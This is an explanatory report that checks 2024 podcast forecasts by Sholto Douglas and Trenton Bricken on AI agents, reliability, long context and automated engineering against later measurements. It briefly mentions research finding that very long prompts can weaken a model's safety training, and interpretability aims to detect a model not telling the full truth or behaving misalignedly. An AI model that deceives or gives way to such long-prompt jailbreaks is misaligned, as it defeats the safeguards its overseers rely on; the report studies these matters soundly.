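# Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken's 2024 expectations for AI agents and interpretability, and how they turned out

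## What did Douglas and Bricken expect in March 2024, and by when?

In March 2024, the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken spent three hours on the Dwarkesh Podcast discussing how large language models work and what they would soon be able to do. These models are neural networks that learn to predict text, and they underlie chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, who is a friend of both men, released the conversation on 28 March as *How to Build & Understand GPT-7's Mind*. He has since renamed the episode on the podcast's site, where the transcript is now titled *How LLMs actually think*.

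In March 2024, Douglas was working on Gemini at Google and had been in the field for about a year and a half. He had studied robotics, worked as a consultant at McKinsey and done his own AI research at night before a Google engineer noticed the questions he was asking online and brought him in as an experiment. He mostly worked on inference, which means running a trained model quickly and cheaply, and also advised the teams that train models and design chips.

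Bricken had been at Anthropic for about as long. He had paused a Harvard PhD in neuroscience and machine learning, and according to his web page, he was on Anthropic's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside a model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, published the previous October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had extracted recognisable concepts from a very small language model. Patel opened the episode by joking that Bricken had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

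Both men had a stake in their predictions. Douglas was predicting the progress of a product his employer sold, and Bricken was predicting the success of his own method, though he admitted that years of work on it had left him less sympathetic to rival approaches. They also had better information than outsiders, but they could not discuss some of it, so listeners had no way to check it. When Patel asked whether training on images makes a model better at other tasks, Douglas replied that he couldn't say much. Near the end, he remarked that people in the labs mostly bet on the future from an internal narrative that is hard to share.

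Both still have a professional stake in AI. Douglas later moved to Anthropic, where he was a technical lead in October 2026 as the company prepared to go public, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). Bricken stayed at Anthropic but changed teams. In *Trenton Bricken*, a profile for the research programme MATS, he describes his newer job as getting Claude to detect misaligned behaviour automatically.

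### The terms they used

In *pre-training*, the long first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous quantity of text. The signal is dense because every token brings a small correction. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, and training makes whatever it did more likely if the attempt earned a reward. The reward can come from people who compare two answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. It often arrives only at the end of an attempt, so a chess program may learn nothing from a game except whether it won. If a model never succeeds, it has no reward to learn from.

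*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. *Effective compute* also counts improvements in training methods. If a new technique achieves the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic, that counts as a gain of one order of magnitude, even without more chips.

The *context window* is the amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. Windows were growing fast when the episode came out. Bricken recalled that Anthropic had introduced one of 100,000 tokens less than a year before, and Google had just shown one of a million. Douglas thought people underrated the change, because a model that can read a whole codebase before it starts work begins with roughly the familiarity that a new employee takes weeks to build.

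An *agent* is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Agents were rare in March 2024. In the follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (22 May 2025), the two men recalled that people mostly typed into a chat window and copied the results out by hand.

*Interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. Anthropic's information sheet *Unlocking AI understanding* compares this to neuroscience and describes finding the patterns a model uses to represent ideas like "friendship" or "Paris". Bricken's team called such patterns features and wanted next to find circuits, which are sets of features across a model's layers that work together to produce a behaviour.

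### What they expected

Only three of their expectations came with a date, and the table lists those first. Each timestamp marks the start of the speaker's turn in the transcript on Patel's site. The times in the chapter list that the blog New Savanna (2024) reproduced in May are 52 seconds later, so the same words may come almost a minute later in another copy of the recording.

| Speaker | Time | Expectation | Deadline | How to test it |
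|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas | 00:33:32 | AI does "many of the software engineering tasks" in his working day, and speeds him up dramatically | "Next couple of years": about March 2026 | How much of their coding engineers at AI labs hand to models, and how much faster they work |
| Bricken | 00:34:36 | AI can automate most of his tasks | "Within the next few years, or even sooner": still open | The share of a research engineer's tasks that a model finishes alone |
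| Bricken | 02:55:50 | The tools for finding circuits work really well | Another six months: late September 2024 | What Anthropic had published on circuits in large models by then |
| Douglas | 00:06:36 | One more step in model scale "maybe" brings the extra nine of reliability that agents need | The next larger models | Success rates on long tasks, and whether scale raised them |
| Douglas | 01:02:55 | The next generation is "very smart plus lots of reliability" but no "utter genius" | The next generation | Results of GPT-4's successors on exams and on practical tasks |
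| Douglas | 01:03:53 | Training runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are plausible for private companies | None | Reported cost of single training runs |
| Bricken | 00:36:39 | A whole codebase fits in the context window | "Soon" | Window sizes and prices against the size of real codebases |
| Douglas | 01:23:57 | Early systems look like "agents talking together", not one giant black box | "Near term" | How companies build the agent systems they deploy |
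| Douglas | 01:26:02 | Training on a very sparse reward, such as whether a firm made a profit, is not what works first | None | Which training methods first produced useful agents |

Douglas's dated forecast covered only software engineering tasks. He made it while answering a question about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems which do AI research would speed up their own improvement. He said he spent most of his effort choosing which ideas to test, trying them at several scales, and working out why they failed, rather than typing code. An AI could therefore do many of his software engineering tasks without doing the harder part of his job. He also said computing power was a limit that faster coding would not remove, because the labs already had more experiments to run than their chips could handle.

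His sentence also contains three linked claims: AI does the tasks, so he works much faster, so the field moves faster. Either of the first two could be true even if the next one is false.

Bricken spoke of "most" of his tasks, where Douglas said "many", and was less specific about timing. He called the outcome "very plausible" but said it would need a few more nines of reliability and context windows that were both very long and very cheap. At the time, he said, he could get Claude to write only small modules in his team's code. When Patel pressed him on whether this amounted to an intelligence explosion, Bricken said no, it would accelerate research.

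The six-month estimate is the tightest, though Bricken gave it casually, with an "I don't know" in the middle. His team had just split into three groups. One was scaling up the method for extracting features, one was looking for circuits, and one was trying to get the same success with attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. He thought that tools for finding circuits "in a compelling way" would be working well after six months. He didn't say how large a model the tools would work on, or who would have to find the results compelling.

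Several of the forecasts refer to "nines" of reliability, where a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them about 90% of the time. Because a small gain per step can turn a useless agent into a usable one, Douglas expected agents to arrive more or less suddenly. He thought models like GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, then the strongest from OpenAI and Google, were not quite reliable enough.

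Douglas said that each tenfold increase in compute seemed to add more nines of reliability, while reasoning improved by somewhat less each time. Patel called this a very bearish sign. Douglas answered that the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 had been huge. A minute later he returned to the point unprompted, because he did not want listeners to conclude that models wouldn't get much better. He said even smaller jumps would give "extremely smart, very reliable agents over the next couple of orders of magnitude". He tied this forecast to growth in compute and did not give a year.

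The codebase forecast rests on one ambiguous remark. Patel had just said that fitting the code into the context window did not seem to be what stopped Claude from writing good modules, and Bricken replied, "I think that will be there soon." The most natural reading is that whole codebases would soon fit. Bricken didn't say how large a codebase would fit, or claim that the model would use everything in the window well.

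### What "GPT-7" meant

The original title refers to GPT-7, which did not exist. OpenAI's strongest model at the time was GPT-4. Patel used the company's version numbers to mark increases in effective compute, counting each generation as a hundredfold increase over the one before. By that count, GPT-7 would take a million times as much effective compute as GPT-4.

He chose GPT-7 because of an argument that Bricken traced to the researcher Carl Shulman. Compute can grow very quickly at first, since companies start from a small base and can spend more each year. That growth can't continue once a single model absorbs a noticeable share of the economy. If AI isn't capable enough by then to drive its own progress, improvement slows sharply. Patel put that slowdown at about GPT-7, and Douglas said he generally agreed with the framing.

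Douglas put GPT-4's training budget at roughly $100 million, so a $100 billion run would be a thousandfold increase in spending. A million-fold gain in effective compute would need another factor of a thousand from cheaper computation and better methods. He could also imagine a trillion-dollar run, but as the project of a national consortium.

In the discussion of interpretability, "GPT-7" instead meant any model so capable that someone would have to decide whether releasing it was safe. Bricken said his field would need a lot more progress before he could comfortably approve one.

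OpenAI has not named its models according to Patel's measure, so the name GPT-5 or GPT-6 is not evidence of a hundredfold or ten-thousandfold increase. A forecast about "the next generation" has to be tested against the models that succeeded GPT-4, whatever their makers called them.

### How to grade what they said

Neither speaker gave a probability for any of this, although Bricken's web page at the time described him as a fan of prediction markets who posted forecasts on Metaculus. When the three met again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Patel told them he wished they had recorded predictions the year before. Without probabilities, nobody can score their calibration, meaning whether the things they thought 80% likely happened about 80% of the time. It is still possible to check whether each statement came true as worded and by the time they gave.

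That only works for *forecasts*, statements about the future that events could contradict, and much of what Douglas and Bricken said was not a forecast. The claim that agents had not taken off because they lacked nines of reliability is a *diagnosis* of the situation in March 2024. It can be wrong even if agents later improve on schedule, and Douglas withdrew it in May 2025. Bricken's remark that "ideally" his team would find a circuit that lights up when a model knows it isn't telling the full truth (02:52:22) is a *hope*, and it should not count against him if nobody has found one. Douglas's guess that Google's Gemini programme would move perhaps five times faster with ten times the compute (00:50:26) is a *conditional*, which can be tested only against a case in which the compute arrived and little else changed.

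Vague periods need a fixed meaning before anyone looks at the results. Here, "a couple of years" means two years and "a few years" means three to five, so Bricken's window ends between March 2027 and March 2029. Because he added "or even sooner", he can be proved right early but not yet proved wrong. Where the deadline is "soon" or "the near term", the speaker can be judged on the direction of events but not on their timing.

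Douglas also expressed different levels of confidence in his forecasts. He said the one about software engineering seemed "very clear" to him, so a miss there should count heavily against him. He said "maybe" about the extra nine, so a miss there should count less. He was more tentative still about a $100 billion run, which he called "plausible". A run of that size would prove him right, but if no company ever pays for one, that would not show the idea was implausible in 2024.

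Asked in 2025 what he had expected, Douglas recalled thinking that agents would be a little better at operating a computer, but he made no such forecast on air in 2024. This report therefore counts only the expectations he and Bricken voiced at the time. Both men have since changed jobs, and no outsider has a list of the "tasks" they did in March 2024. The closest substitute is the work of research engineers at the leading labs, measured as Douglas recommended in the episode (00:08:59), by sorting tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days and seeing how often a model completes each kind.

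## Was unreliability what held agents back, and did larger models cure it?

Douglas thought agents were weak because models failed at too many individual steps to chain them into a long task. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*, the transcript of the 2024 episode, Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not stay with a task for hours or weeks, and asked whether longer context windows would help. Douglas said context had not been the limit so far (00:06:36). Because he blamed unreliability, he forecast that agents would arrive suddenly, in a "step function", perhaps with the next larger models.

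Patel objected that the two explanations were the same, since multiplying errors were what made long tasks hard. Douglas agreed that errors multiply, but said this stopped mattering once the success rate on each step was high enough. He thought a model that was good enough at short tasks needed no special ability for long ones.

### The arithmetic of chained steps

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task, then it completes an *n*-step task with probability *pⁿ*.

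| Steps in the task | 90% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 0.004% | 37% |

Each extra nine lets the model attempt a task about ten times longer at the same odds.

In most real work, one error doesn't have to ruin the task. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If it gets 90% of steps right at the first attempt, and catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only 1% of steps stay wrong. Its chance of finishing ten steps correctly is 35% without these repairs and 90% with them. An agent can therefore become more reliable by recovering better as well as by making fewer mistakes, and a developer might train recovery without making the model larger.

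One error can also make others more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models repeat a very easy step. Each model received a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it saw one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total meant the model had failed to carry out a procedure it already had.

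All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best performer, an open model called Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken about 69 turns. To find out why accuracy fell, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. They suspect that pre-training causes this, because it trains a model to continue the patterns in a text.

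These results partly support Douglas. Larger models kept going for more turns, even when smaller ones started out just as accurate. But larger models still became less accurate after their own mistakes, including models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). This effect disappeared in the versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

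The same team then measured how many of these additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not do four. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did more than 100, Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 and GPT-5 did 2,176. The two DeepSeek models are the same size, so size cannot explain the gap between them. Some of the gap must come from writing out the working, which only R1 did. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on this task is necessary for long real-world work but far from sufficient.

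### Grading agents by the length of the task

Douglas complained in 2024 that academic tests mostly posed one problem at a time, and he wanted tests graded by task length. He liked SWE-bench, in which models try to fix reported faults in real software projects, but he estimated that its tasks took under an hour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published something close to the grading he wanted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

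METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long successful attempts take. Each agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length, and the *time horizon* is the length at which that chance is 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon has roughly even odds on work that takes a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes much faster.

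The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, while the 2025 paper had found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with signs of a recent acceleration.

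The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. Few people will spend days on a test task, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

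Agents' time horizons seem to have grown gradually rather than in a sudden step. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility if developers scaled up reinforcement learning and got very large training runs to work. By his account, both kinds of scaling happened without any very large jump. He put the doubling time at around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which is faster but still continuous growth. The trend was regular enough to extrapolate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled forecasting in January that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March she thought this much too low, but it turned out close to METR's November figure, allowing for the change of tasks.

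A weaker version of Douglas's intuition holds. Under the simple model of multiplying errors, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, an agent goes from 10% to 90% success on a job of fixed length in about 16 months. A firm that tried an agent, gave up and came back a year and a half later might well call that sudden. Bricken made a related point in the 2024 episode, citing work by the researcher Rylan Schaeffer on abilities that seem to appear suddenly because a test gives no credit until every part of an answer is right. Douglas agreed that a smoother measure would reveal the underlying progress, which is in tension with his own talk of a step.

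### What even odds leave out

A 50% success rate is below one nine, or 90%. Converting METR's figure to the reliability Douglas was talking about requires a model of how success falls as tasks get longer. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple one, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate therefore has a half-life, halving each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. On that assumption, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80%, 4.1 hours at 90% and only 23 minutes at 99%. These figures are calculated from Ord's model, and METR has not measured a 99% horizon. It says that doing so would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

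Ord's model seems to overestimate 80% horizons where measurements exist. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where Ord's model would predict 44 minutes at 80%. If the measured ratio between the two horizons held for the best models of November 2026, their 80% horizon would be closer to five hours than nine.

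METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same pace as the 50% horizon. If so, Ord's model implies that the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by roughly 22 months. Agents that can do a task half the time today would then need almost two more years to become reliable enough to do it unsupervised.

Ordinary work seems to be harder still for agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of agents. His ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. His benchmark figure of 26.7 hours at 80% success is a reconstruction, and METR itself reports up to 27 hours at only 50%, so his headline gap of 133 times is probably too large. Even compared with five hours, the OpenAI figure is too short by a factor of about 25. Some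 of the remaining gap may come from staff giving agents tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum.

Similarly, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models actual work tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute sets for employees. METR's November update also included some open-ended work. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is hard to describe as a shortage of nines of reliability, because a model with a 0% success rate may be unreliable or may simply lack the ability.

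### The disagreement of May 2025

Douglas had moved towards this view well before those results. When Patel reminded him of the nines on the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, he said his earlier description was "probably not what's limiting them". He thought agents could now handle intellectually very difficult problems if they were narrow and well defined. Agents struggled when they lacked context, when a change ran across many files, or when they had to work out the task by trying things. His new rule of thumb was that a model does well wherever someone can give it a good feedback loop, and struggles elsewhere.

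Bricken disagreed. He thought insufficient reliability had held agents back in 2024 and still did. He also thought average users underestimated what models could do with careful prompting and the right tools, and he attributed much of the models' apparent lack of creativity to "a skill issue" on the human side.

We can tell these explanations apart by letting the agent try the same task again. If the problem is unreliability, a second attempt will often succeed, but if the agent fails every time, something else is missing. METR reported that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

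Each man was right about part of the problem. Bricken's point about nines of reliability applies to the third of tasks with mixed results, which GPT-5 could do but not dependably, and not to the third it never solved. METR's tasks are also self-contained by design, and METR gives the people it times the same instructions as the agents. This mostly removes the problem of missing context that Douglas complained about, so results from work inside a real company would probably support his view more.

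Douglas was partly right in 2024 when he named unreliability as the main obstacle for agents. It was a real obstacle, and reducing it produced agents that people use, but it was one of several. The 2025 METR paper attributed the growth in time horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use.

Douglas also made a new forecast in that conversation and asked listeners to hold him to it. He expected that between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would be able to do close to a day of a junior engineer's work, or a couple of hours of "quite competent, independent work". Cotra, who works at METR, reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours in late 2025 and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. The uncertainty range for the second figure is wide, from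 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is most of a working day.

METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, which makes them a fair match for a junior engineer. Scaled by GPT-5's ratio, the 12 hours would be a little over two at 80% success, which happens to fit the other half of the forecast. Douglas was therefore right about self-contained programming tasks, and the agents came within the period he gave.

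### More scale or different training?

In 2024 Douglas guessed that the extra nine of reliability would come from the next increase in model scale. OpenAI tried roughly that in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far and which did not reason at length before answering. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers because the much cheaper GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many important tasks.

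The gains in agents came mostly from reinforcement learning rather than larger models. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first of its *reasoning models*, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Its successor, o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Asked in May 2025 what had changed in a year, Douglas named reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which each attempt is graded automatically. He said it had finally produced "expert human reliability and performance" where the feedback was good enough, but that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

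Labs spent little on this stage at first. Patel recalled a blog post in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the spending at around $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for the base model. Labs wanted to be sure of the method before they paid for it at scale, a delay Douglas compared to waiting for a better rocket before launching a space mission. OpenAI had then used ten times as much compute on o3 as on o1, so scale mattered again, but this time in a new kind of training.

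One objection is that reinforcement learning taught the models nothing new. Patel cited a paper from Tsinghua University in which base models, given enough attempts, could answer as many questions as their reasoning versions. Douglas replied that the experiment used small open models and probably little compute, and that DeepMind's game-playing systems had learned superhuman play from reward alone. Even if the Tsinghua result holds for the largest models, reinforcement learning can still turn an answer that a model finds once in a hundred attempts into one it finds nearly every time. That is what Douglas meant by adding nines of reliability, and Bricken made the same point.

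Pre-training still mattered, because reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur. Pre-training gives language models enough knowledge to solve some tasks from the start, so they avoid the long stretch of failure seen in older game-playing systems. A larger base model may also succeed more often and so learn faster, which makes it impossible to separate the effects of scale and reinforcement learning cleanly.

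Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25, so these models used at most about five times as much compute. Douglas had expected very reliable agents "over the next couple of orders of magnitude". Anthropic got agents with time horizons of many hours from less than one order of magnitude more raw compute. Kaplan's figures cover only one company, and he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better methods.

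Douglas also said in 2024 that learning from a very sparse reward would not be what worked first (01:26:02). He was talking about training a whole firm of agents on whether the firm made a profit, a signal that might arrive once a quarter and depend on thousands of decisions. Reinforcement learning did work first, but this doesn't contradict him, because useful agents came from much denser rewards, as he had suggested they would. A test suite, for example, can check one piece of work within minutes, and a developer can run it millions of times.

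### What the largest runs cost

The modest compute figures are also relevant to Douglas's view that private companies could plausibly pay for training runs of $1 billion, $10 billion and eventually $100 billion. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100s, assuming they run at 40% of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, not far above the $100 million Douglas gave for GPT-4. This rough estimate for the final run excludes salaries, failed attempts and earlier experiments.

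Other developers have spent more on a single model. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million to train, with a large share of the compute going to reinforcement learning. That is about half the smallest sum Douglas named and 0.5% of the largest.

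## Did long context and automated engineering arrive as they expected?

In the 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Douglas linked long context to automated engineering. He imagined a model that reads a whole codebase and is "onboarded immediately" (00:52:39). A programmer could then give it subtasks and would code "multiple times faster". He called this very plausible, but said nobody had good tests of it. The forecast depends on whether it is practical for models to take in so much text, whether they can use it, and whether engineers then get faster.

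### The cost of a long prompt

Douglas thought people overestimated how much computation *attention* adds for long texts (00:10:50). Attention is the operation in which each token draws on the tokens before it, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs to compare. A common view at the time was that this would keep long context impractical. But each token also passes through layers whose computation depends on the model's width (how many numbers it uses to represent a token), not on the length of the text. In a large model, these layers account for most of the computation until the text gets very long.

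In a standard design of width *d*, the fixed work is about 24*d*² operations per token in each layer. Attention averages about 2*nd* over a text of *n* tokens, so the two are equal when *n* = 12*d*. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288, so its crossover is near 147,000 tokens. Douglas was therefore right about the 100,000-token windows of 2023. At a million tokens, attention in such a model would take almost seven times as much arithmetic as everything else.

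Douglas added that when a model generates text, the computation needed for each new token grows only in proportion to the length of the text before it. Memory is a bigger problem, because the model must store information about every earlier token. A model with GPT-3's layout would need about 4.7 terabytes for a million tokens, the combined memory of nearly 60 Nvidia H100 chips. Newer designs store far less, partly because many attention heads share the same stored values.

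Bricken had asked for context that was "super long and very cheap", and prices did fall. In mid-2024 Google charged $7 per million input tokens for the longest Gemini 1.5 Pro prompts. In April 2025 OpenAI charged $2 per million for GPT-4.1. By March 2026 Anthropic charged its ordinary price of $5 per million for Claude Opus 4.6 prompts of up to a million tokens, and a tenth of that for text it had recently processed. But the usual maximum was still the million tokens that Google had shown before the episode.

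A million tokens holds about 75,000 lines of code, by Anthropic's estimate. That covers many small projects, but mature ones can run to more than a million lines. Agents get around this by searching the code and opening only the files they need. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in May 2025, Bricken said it still felt odd that an agent could fetch its own context and store facts in a memory system. He had expected whole codebases to fit in the context window soon. That came true only for small codebases, and for large ones it mattered less than he had thought.

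Models were also slow to use their long context windows well. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 by hiding a sentence in a long text and asking the model to retrieve it, and Patel objected in 2024 that people want more than recall of a single fact. *NoLiMa*, a 2025 paper by Modarressi and colleagues, made the test harder by asking questions that shared almost no words with the hidden sentence. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, and 11 of the 13 models lost more than half of their short-text score. Later models did much better on another hard test, which hides eight near-identical requests in a text and asks for the response to one of them. At a million tokens, Anthropic reported 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76% for Opus 4.6, released about four months later. By that measure, it took about two years from the first million-token windows for models to use them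 well.

### Learning a language or a game from the prompt

Douglas's main evidence for long context was how Gemini 1.5 handled Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Google's researchers gave the model about 500 pages of reference grammar, a word list of some 2,000 entries and about 400 extra sentences with translations. Douglas said the model had learned the language better than a human expert could in a couple of months. In its technical report, Google claimed only that the model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.

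In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock and colleagues tested which part of the book improved translation. They separated its translated example sentences from its grammar explanations and found that almost all of the improvement came from the examples. A conventional translation model they trained on the examples did about as well as a language model with the whole book in its prompt. They found no evidence that the language models used the explanations effectively for translation.

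The model still learned from its prompt, but more from translated examples than from explanations of grammar. A codebase is an easier case because it consists almost entirely of examples in programming languages the model already knows. The conventions that a new employee learns from colleagues are harder to learn this way, because often nobody has written them down.

Bricken expected research to show that very long prompts could weaken a model's safety training, and Anthropic published such a finding within a week of the episode.

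Douglas also guessed that a model might learn an Atari game "out of the box" if someone showed it a few hundred or a thousand frames labelled with the right actions (00:02:02). Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested something close to this in *LMAct*, a benchmark published in December 2024. They gave models prompts of up to a million tokens, containing as many as 512 full episodes of expert play, for tasks that included chess, crosswords and the Atari game Phoenix. The models, among them Gemini 1.5 Pro, rarely reached the expert's level. Extra demonstrations often made little difference, though some models improved steadily on a few tasks.

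So the guess was wrong for the models of 2024. Later successes at games don't really test it. In May 2025 Bricken said each new Claude model was getting further through Pokémon, though the play was painful to watch and seemed held back by the model's use of memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue the same month, helped by software that gave it maps and information about the state of the game. Neither model learned the game from labelled frames. Pokémon also lets players take as long as they like over each move, and many guides to it are online.

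### How much engineering did AI take over?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reports an early METR test of whether AI speeds up experienced programmers. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects averaging more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly of an hour or two, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most of them used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

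The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed they had saved 20%. The reasons METR suggested included that the developers knew their projects very well and that the models lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The trial took place in the first half of 2025, before Douglas's deadline, but it is a strong counterexample to the idea that a model could be onboarded at once.

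METR started a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers from the original group now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved. Many developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not time people properly when they ran several agents at once.

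Anthropic's own figures are higher. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. In 2026 the company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. It also reported a survey in which staff estimated their productivity gain from a newer model, Mythos, at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a survey in Anthropic's February risk report because of its small sample and framing. METR's trial is a good reason for such doubts, since the developers in it were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them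 down.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the company's median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at list prices, and agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

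In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished tasks with no human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so better models may not explain the whole rise.

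Success also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. Douglas mostly worked on inference in 2024, so his work then seems to have been among the harder kinds to automate.

Douglas's forecast had a deadline of about March 2026. The first part, that AI would do many of his software engineering tasks, came true, and Anthropic's staff were already using Claude for most of their work in summer 2025. It is less certain that the dramatic speed-up he also predicted had arrived by the deadline. At OpenAI, the median researcher had barely begun to rely on agents in January 2026, and the big changes came over the following eight months. For a typical researcher at a leading lab, Douglas was right about the direction but perhaps half a year too early. The delay counts against him a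 little because he had called this forecast "very clear", but few outsiders in 2024 could have made a more accurate one.

Bricken said AI could automate most of his tasks, and he allowed until at least 2027 for that to happen. His prediction has not yet come true, as OpenAI's agents still finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, though the share they finish doubled in seven months.

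Douglas was also right to expect "agents talking together." OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, and some of those agents start others. Douglas had thought people would want separate parts they could inspect and trust, but developers seem to split the work mainly so agents can run in parallel without filling up a single context window.

### Computer use lagged behind

In May 2025 Douglas said software engineering was roughly on track, but computer use, meaning operating ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard, was a little behind what he had expected. He called the delay a temporary lapse. He said programming had advanced first partly because its results are so easy to verify. The results of many office tasks are harder to verify.

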